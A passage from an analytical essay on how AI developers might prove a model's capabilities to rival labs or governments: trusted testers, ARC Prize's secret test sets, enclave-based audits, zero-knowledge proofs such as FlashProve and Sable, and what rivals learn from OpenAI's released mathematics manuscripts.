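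No institute appears to have both the skill to do this job and the confidence of the American and Chinese governments. Beijing has little reason to believe a British institute's high score for an American model, since Britain is an American ally and might like Beijing to think the model strong. It would have more reason to believe a low score. Governments that distrust each other accept outside inspectors in other fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material. But those inspectors mostly measure something physical, whereas an AI tester has to invent hard tasks, judge the results and keep up with a field that changes every few months. AISI had about three years of practice before it tested Mythos.

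Dividing the work would reduce the trust required. The rival could write the tasks and the answer key, and a tester from a neutral country could run them and return only the score. Using two testers from different countries, each marking separately, would reduce it further. If each had a 1% chance of passing on a false result and their failures were independent, both would fail in only one of every 10,000 tests on average. Their failures wouldn't be independent if the developer fooled both in the same way, for example by secretly answering with a bigger model than the one it claimed to be showing. Each additional tester would also hold another copy of the transcripts, which could leak.

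### Keeping the questions secret

Testing a closed model over an API also leaks information to the model's owner, because the questions go to its servers. The owner can save the questions, have its staff solve them, and train its next model on the solutions. After that, repeating the test no longer shows whether the model can solve such questions on its own.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, deals with this by keeping some tasks more secret than others. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, but only after their providers agree not to retain the data. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, calls "theoretically free from leakage". According to eWeek, ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation, semi-private and private sets have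 120 tasks each and are matched so that scores are comparable.

ARC Prize calls the middle set semi-private because it accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and tracks the difference between scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a shrinking difference may mean they have started training on the semi-private ones too, or that models have actually become better at puzzles.

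ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other. That margin is strict for sets of 120 tasks. If the tasks were independent draws, an honest system that solves half of them would miss it by chance nearly two times in three.

The private set is safer because teams submit their systems to be tested on it without receiving the questions. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to run on the competition platform Kaggle. ARC Prize (2025) promised to report results on the private set only once, after the contest had closed, and only to teams that had published their solutions. Reporting once matters because repeated scores leak information about the hidden answers. A score out of 120 carries up to seven bits of that information, and a team that changes a few answers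 at a time and watches the score can work out which ones are right.

The contest doesn't include the strongest commercial models. ARC Prize (2025) announced that the best entry scored 24% on the private set, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified, scored 37.6%. To enter the contest, Anthropic would have had to hand over the model's weights and then publish them. The contest also limits how much computing an entry can use, so the two scores don't measure the same thing.

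A rival that tests a developer's model only once can follow the simpler rule of writing new tasks and never reusing them. The developer still sees the tasks, so the rival loses the work of writing them and gives away whatever they reveal about the problems it is stuck on. The developer needs its own rule, because an organisation that guards its questions carefully can still publish the model's answers. ARC Prize posts models' outputs on its public tasks, and for ARC-AGI-3 it publishes replays that show every move a model made.

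### A sealed computer that signs the result

A developer can have its model tested without seeing the questions or showing the evaluator the model, if the test runs inside a machine whose contents neither side can read. *NDAI Agreements* proposed such a machine for bargaining over inventions, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) built one for testing models. They used a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also holds a signing key that nobody can extract.

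1. The enclave starts, makes a pair of encryption keys and publishes a signed statement that links the public key to the exact software it is running.
2. The developer checks the statement and sends its model in encrypted form. The auditor sends the questions and the marking program in the same way.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. It signs a second statement, which ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program, and publishes it in a public log.

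A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Users who later talk to the model through an enclave can check that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

This arrangement addresses several suspicions that lead a rival to ask for more answers. The enclave runs the model itself, so the developer can't have experts type the solutions. The marking program sets the number of attempts. The developer never sees the questions, so the rival can reuse them next year. To rule out special preparation, the rival should wait for the model's fingerprint before sending the questions.

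The prototype was slow. It ran on Amazon's servers without graphics chips, and memory limits forced Schnabl and colleagues to use a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Inside the enclave, this model wrote 1.84 tokens a second and answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a broad exam, compared with 202 tokens a second and 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. At the enclave's speed, the 20-task test would take about 60 hours.

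It also cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the cost of the enclave, since it matches the price of the same processors running without one. Schnabl and colleagues think graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they noted in 2025 that such chips couldn't yet be combined to hold a model too big for one. The leading companies are working on this problem for their own reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, announces research on similar tools to protect its model weights and its users' data.

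The rival still has to trust whoever made the chip. The main systems that Schnabl and colleagues discuss are made by Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American, so a Chinese official would have to believe that no American agency could obtain the signing key or a back door. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would help, because someone would have to break all of them to produce a false score. But breaking any one enclave could then expose both the weights and the questions. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which need physical access, so the two sides would also have to agree on who keeps the computer.

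The marking program also poses a risk to the developer, because an auditor could write one that leaks parts of the weights through the result. If the enclave releases only a whole number from 0 to 20, each test can leak at most 4.4 bits, which is negligible when the weights fill terabytes. A long report with a comment on every task could leak much more.

### Proving the score mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, the rival wouldn't need to trust a tester or a chip maker. Such a proof lets a checker confirm that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers used in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied these proofs to test scores. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights and translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct run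 must satisfy. It runs the model on the test questions as usual, then computes a proof for each question that weights with this fingerprint produce the given answer. It can announce the score at once and deliver the proofs later.

The simplest package bundles all these proofs, but it includes the model's answers. South and colleagues warn that someone could train a copycat on those answers, citing the 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues. They therefore describe an outer proof, wrapped around the others, that checks each answer against the key inside the proof and reveals only the score. This is straightforward when the answer is a label or a single word. If the model writes programs, the outer proof would also have to run them, which they call much harder.

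The obstacle has been computing time. Proving one token from a language model of 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, the 400,000 tokens of the 20-task test would take 35 years, though many machines could share the work. Later systems improved quickly. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved outputs from a model of the same size on a laptop, and *ZKTorch* (2025) did so for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

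As late as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) called such proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. In September, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reported a run on a 70-billion-parameter model that reduced the computation by proving only a sample of the layers. On 2 November, Anthropic published FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its speed on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but takes less computation to prove because it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for an older system, VerInf, on the same model. Also in November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 32-billion-parameter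 Qwen model that uses all its parameters for every token.

| System | Parameters | Published proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| *Jolt Atlas* | 250,000 | 14 seconds |
| *ZKTorch* | 117 million | 599 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
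| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens |

The systems ran on different hardware and different amounts of text, so only the last two rows are closely comparable. If Anthropic's account of both systems is right, FlashProve was more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf. Proofs may also be feasible for an even larger model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

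Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the graphics-chip time of ordinary use. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. But FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, about a twentieth of a 20,000-token answer. Sable can prove 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, so twenty answers of that length would take a little over two hours on one graphics chip.

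Sable's drawback, by contrast, is that it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and intends the current system for open models. Twenty proofs is far fewer, but a developer may not want to rely on the estimate to protect its most valuable file.

### What a proof leaves open

FlashProve and Sable prove which model produced an answer, but the checker can read that answer. According to Infobae, checking a FlashProve proof requires the question, the answer and the fingerprint. The proof hides the weights, but a rival that checks it can train on the answer. Showing only the score would require the outer proof that South and colleagues described. Nobody appears to have built one for a model close to this size, let alone for tasks that require running a program or judging an argument. The developer also sees the rival's questions because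 it has to run the model on them, whereas an enclave would hide them from the developer.

The proved model also differs slightly from the one on sale. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, whose results can vary slightly between machines, so both systems prove a version that uses whole numbers. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on a school maths test and a broad exam. But small differences add up over a long reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from the ordinary version of Maverick with the whole-number version's first choice at each token, and none matched throughout. In its main benchmark, FlashProve checked only one token per request. An optional mode checks every token by a looser standard, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) works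 on proving full replies.

A strict proof can also rule out secret repeated attempts. Sable draws its random choices from a number that the client supplies, so the developer can't generate several answers and submit the best. FlashProve doesn't check random choices. Neither system can detect whether the model was trained on similar questions, so the developer should publish the fingerprint before the rival chooses the questions.

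Infobae notes that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, which a leading company may also want to keep secret. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. The mathematics behind the protocol has a computer-checked proof, but the fast program that most people would use to check results does not. The two gave the same result in every test.

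For now, an outside tester could combine these methods. The developer would send its answers and their proofs to the tester, who would check the proofs, mark the answers and pass on only the score. The tester could then be sure that the developer hadn't used a more expensive model to inflate the score. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* lists this among the tricks that the researchers hope to stop. A second tester could repeat the marking from the same files without using the model again. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

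## What a rival learns from knowing something can be done

A rival can learn from a published score that some model can earn it, even without seeing any of the model's answers. When AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step network attack, every other laboratory learned that a language model could do so. Knowledge that a result is achievable is existence information. Method information is knowledge of how somebody achieved it, such as what kind of exercises the model trained on. Both influence people's decisions, whereas training signal changes a student model's weights. For example, a manager may fund a project that had looked hopeless, or a researcher may drop an approach that someone else has beaten.

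Hiding, altering or marking a model's outputs does not keep rivals from getting existence information, the knowledge that a capability is possible. If a demonstration convinces a rival that a model did something, the rival also learns that a model can do it.

Epoch AI calls the effect of knowing that something can be done a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and a competitor ran a faster one within seven weeks. The effect is hard to measure in AI because announcements usually include hints about the method, and followers often also have papers, gossip or a rival's outputs to work from.

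### AlphaFold 2 and o1

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Its results in the CASP14 prediction contest came out on 30 November 2020. Seven and a half months later, on 15 July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. Distillation can't explain this, because outsiders couldn't run AlphaFold 2 in the meantime and so couldn't collect its outputs in bulk. By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold's predictions for the contest's proteins averaged 80.3 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the true shape, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the computing power.

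But Baker's group knew more than that DeepMind had succeeded. According to Epoch AI, it knew that AlphaFold 2 used a single network to predict a protein's shape from the sequences of related proteins, that the network used attention (a way of weighing which parts of the input matter to each other), and that its last part treated a rotated protein as the same protein. It didn't know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training tricks, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold was published. The ten-point gap is a rough measure of how much those details mattered, though DeepMind's extra computing power must account for some of it. The group had also come second in the contest, so few other followers would have been as well prepared.

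OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and hid its reasoning traces from users. Other laboratories had their own reasoning models within months.

| Released | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 |
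| 20 January 2025 | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | 19 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 |

OpenAI revealed some of its method in the announcement. It credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning, reported that scores kept rising with more training and more thinking time, and published several complete reasoning traces. Much of the rest was already public. In February 2024 DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, and in July Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. If DeepSeek obtained OpenAI's reasoning traces, as OpenAI has alleged, it may also have learned from those, although R1-Zero learned to reason without any example answers.

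The release dates are also weak evidence of when each laboratory worked out the method. Epoch AI passes on a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic had its own version about two weeks after the announcement, five months before it released one. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the followers were probably further behind than the table suggests.

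The announcement plausibly settled an argument inside other laboratories about how to allocate their chips. I can't find a way to separate that effect from the effect of the method information that came with it.

### A rumour about a prize problem

The closest example of a rival learning only that something can be done is a rumour that reached OpenAI on 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's account, quoted at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a solution to the $1 million problem of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

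The rumour was wrong. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* explains that it probably referred to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time. They had solved three closely related problems with a lot of help from AI models. OpenAI looked for a solution because it believed a rival already had one, and was the first to find it.

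OpenAI says the rumour wasn't the only thing that prompted its effort. Its model, which it had been training only since 28 August, had also suddenly improved. Buckmaster alleges that information about the method leaked too. According to Scientific American, he says OpenAI turned to "forcing", an often neglected part of the problem that concerns an outside push on the fluid, after learning of his work. The two men had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, so there is also a dispute about whether the drafts helped train its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

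Willison draws a parallel with computer security, where a rumour that a program has an unpatched flaw may now be enough reason to have agents search for it. A developer that proved its model's hacking skill by naming the programs the model had broken into would show rivals where to look. Rivals would learn much less from a count of the flaws.

### When the news is worth little

A rival that expected the result anyway learns almost nothing from hearing about it. Suppose it thinks there is a probability a that the result is within reach of current methods, and a probability b that it would succeed itself if so. An attempt costs C and success is worth V, so the attempt is worth making if

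a × b × V > C

Willison priced the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens that went into Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth $50 million to a company and that the company has a 50% chance of succeeding if the problem can be solved. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the problem could be solved, it would expect a return of $2.5 million, less than the cost, and would not try. Once it believed that someone had succeeded, it would expect $25 million and start. A company that had already put the chance at 40% would have expected $10 million and started without the news.

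Leading laboratories can usually predict a rival's next step, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and watch scores rise from one model to the next. Newspapers, for example, reported on OpenAI's Strawberry project before the company released it as o1. But a result that everyone expected does little to persuade a rival that its developer is ahead. A demonstration that does persuade a rival of this will often also change its view of what is possible.

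The news also doesn't change b, and Epoch AI's scepticism about strong claims for copying is mostly about b. A follower that instantly knew how a new model worked would still need a training run, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. It would also have to find out what works in practice. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that knowing what others have done doesn't remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms in related technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value grows by 2% to 3%. It admits that this isn't directly comparable, but doubts that such effects could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It expects more from distillation, which it thinks may bring several-fold savings.

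Epoch AI also argues that richer and poorer laboratories copy each other. Richer laboratories read the academic literature and can take ideas from poorer laboratories, especially those that publish their models, and researchers move in both directions.

The Navier–Stokes episode, five months after Epoch AI wrote this, fits the second argument better than the first. Two people with ordinary access to commercial models had the head start, and OpenAI overtook them in days with 10,000 agents. But OpenAI didn't need a new training run, because it already had a model that could do the work. The delay Epoch AI describes protects a leader whose rivals would have to build a better model. It gives less protection when a rival's model already has the ability and nobody has thought it worth the money to try.

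### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts but gave no access to the model that had produced them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI claimed progress on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor its prompts.

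This is unusually good evidence of strength in one respect, which is that it would be hard to fake. These were open problems, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers, and it is hard to imagine a company secretly hiring enough mathematicians to solve hundreds of them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. That would be roughly 156 of the 372. A rival can run the check on its own machines without trusting a tester or a chip maker.

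However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A careful rival would have to read the formal statements itself and judge whether the results are new, which Lean can't establish.

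The results without a Lean version are weaker evidence. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and, according to Techno-Science, revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

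How easily OpenAI's model got these math results matters more to a rival than whether every one is right. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, so the rival has only OpenAI's word. OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others repeat the results.

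The success rate is uncertain too. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced something worth publishing about 9% of the time. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, and OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's query about that. A rival can't tell from the manuscripts how the model would do on problems the rival chose.

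A student model could learn something from OpenAI's 722 math manuscripts, and their open-source licence lets a rival get them without lying. If they average 30 pages of 700 tokens, they total about 15 million tokens, one and a half times the size of Alpaca's training set and a tiny fraction of R1's. But they leave out the search that led to each proof. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 groups of results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A student trained on the rest would have no examples of failed attempts, and might learn to imitate the style of a research paper without learning to find proofs.

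The Lean statements could serve as reinforcement learning tasks, since the checker can reward a student for any valid proof. But there are only a couple of hundred, far fewer than the 1,389 problems that were enough in *LIMR*, and many may be too hard for a student to solve even once.

Human mathematicians may get more out of the release than models do. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier set of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, says that a disproof OpenAI published in May had already inspired further work. But readers have to be able to follow the text. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The manuscripts contain methods for proving theorems but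 almost nothing about how to build a model that proves them.

A rival can learn a lot about what can be done from the proofs OpenAI released, because each correct proof shows that a current model can solve that problem. The rival could run its own model on the same problems and find out how far behind it is without using OpenAI's model, provided its own model's training data predates the release.

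OpenAI has also made claims without publishing the work behind them. In September it said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems but didn't name them, so rivals had no particular problem to attack. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense required by another Millennium Prize problem. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct", Hindustan Times reports.

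For a developer worried about rivals, naming a problem it says it has solved while withholding the proof is close to the worst option. Outsiders can't check the claim, so it is poor evidence of the developer's strength, but a rival that half believes it may start its own search, as OpenAI did in September because of a false rumour. If the developer publishes the proof with the claim, no rival can get there first.
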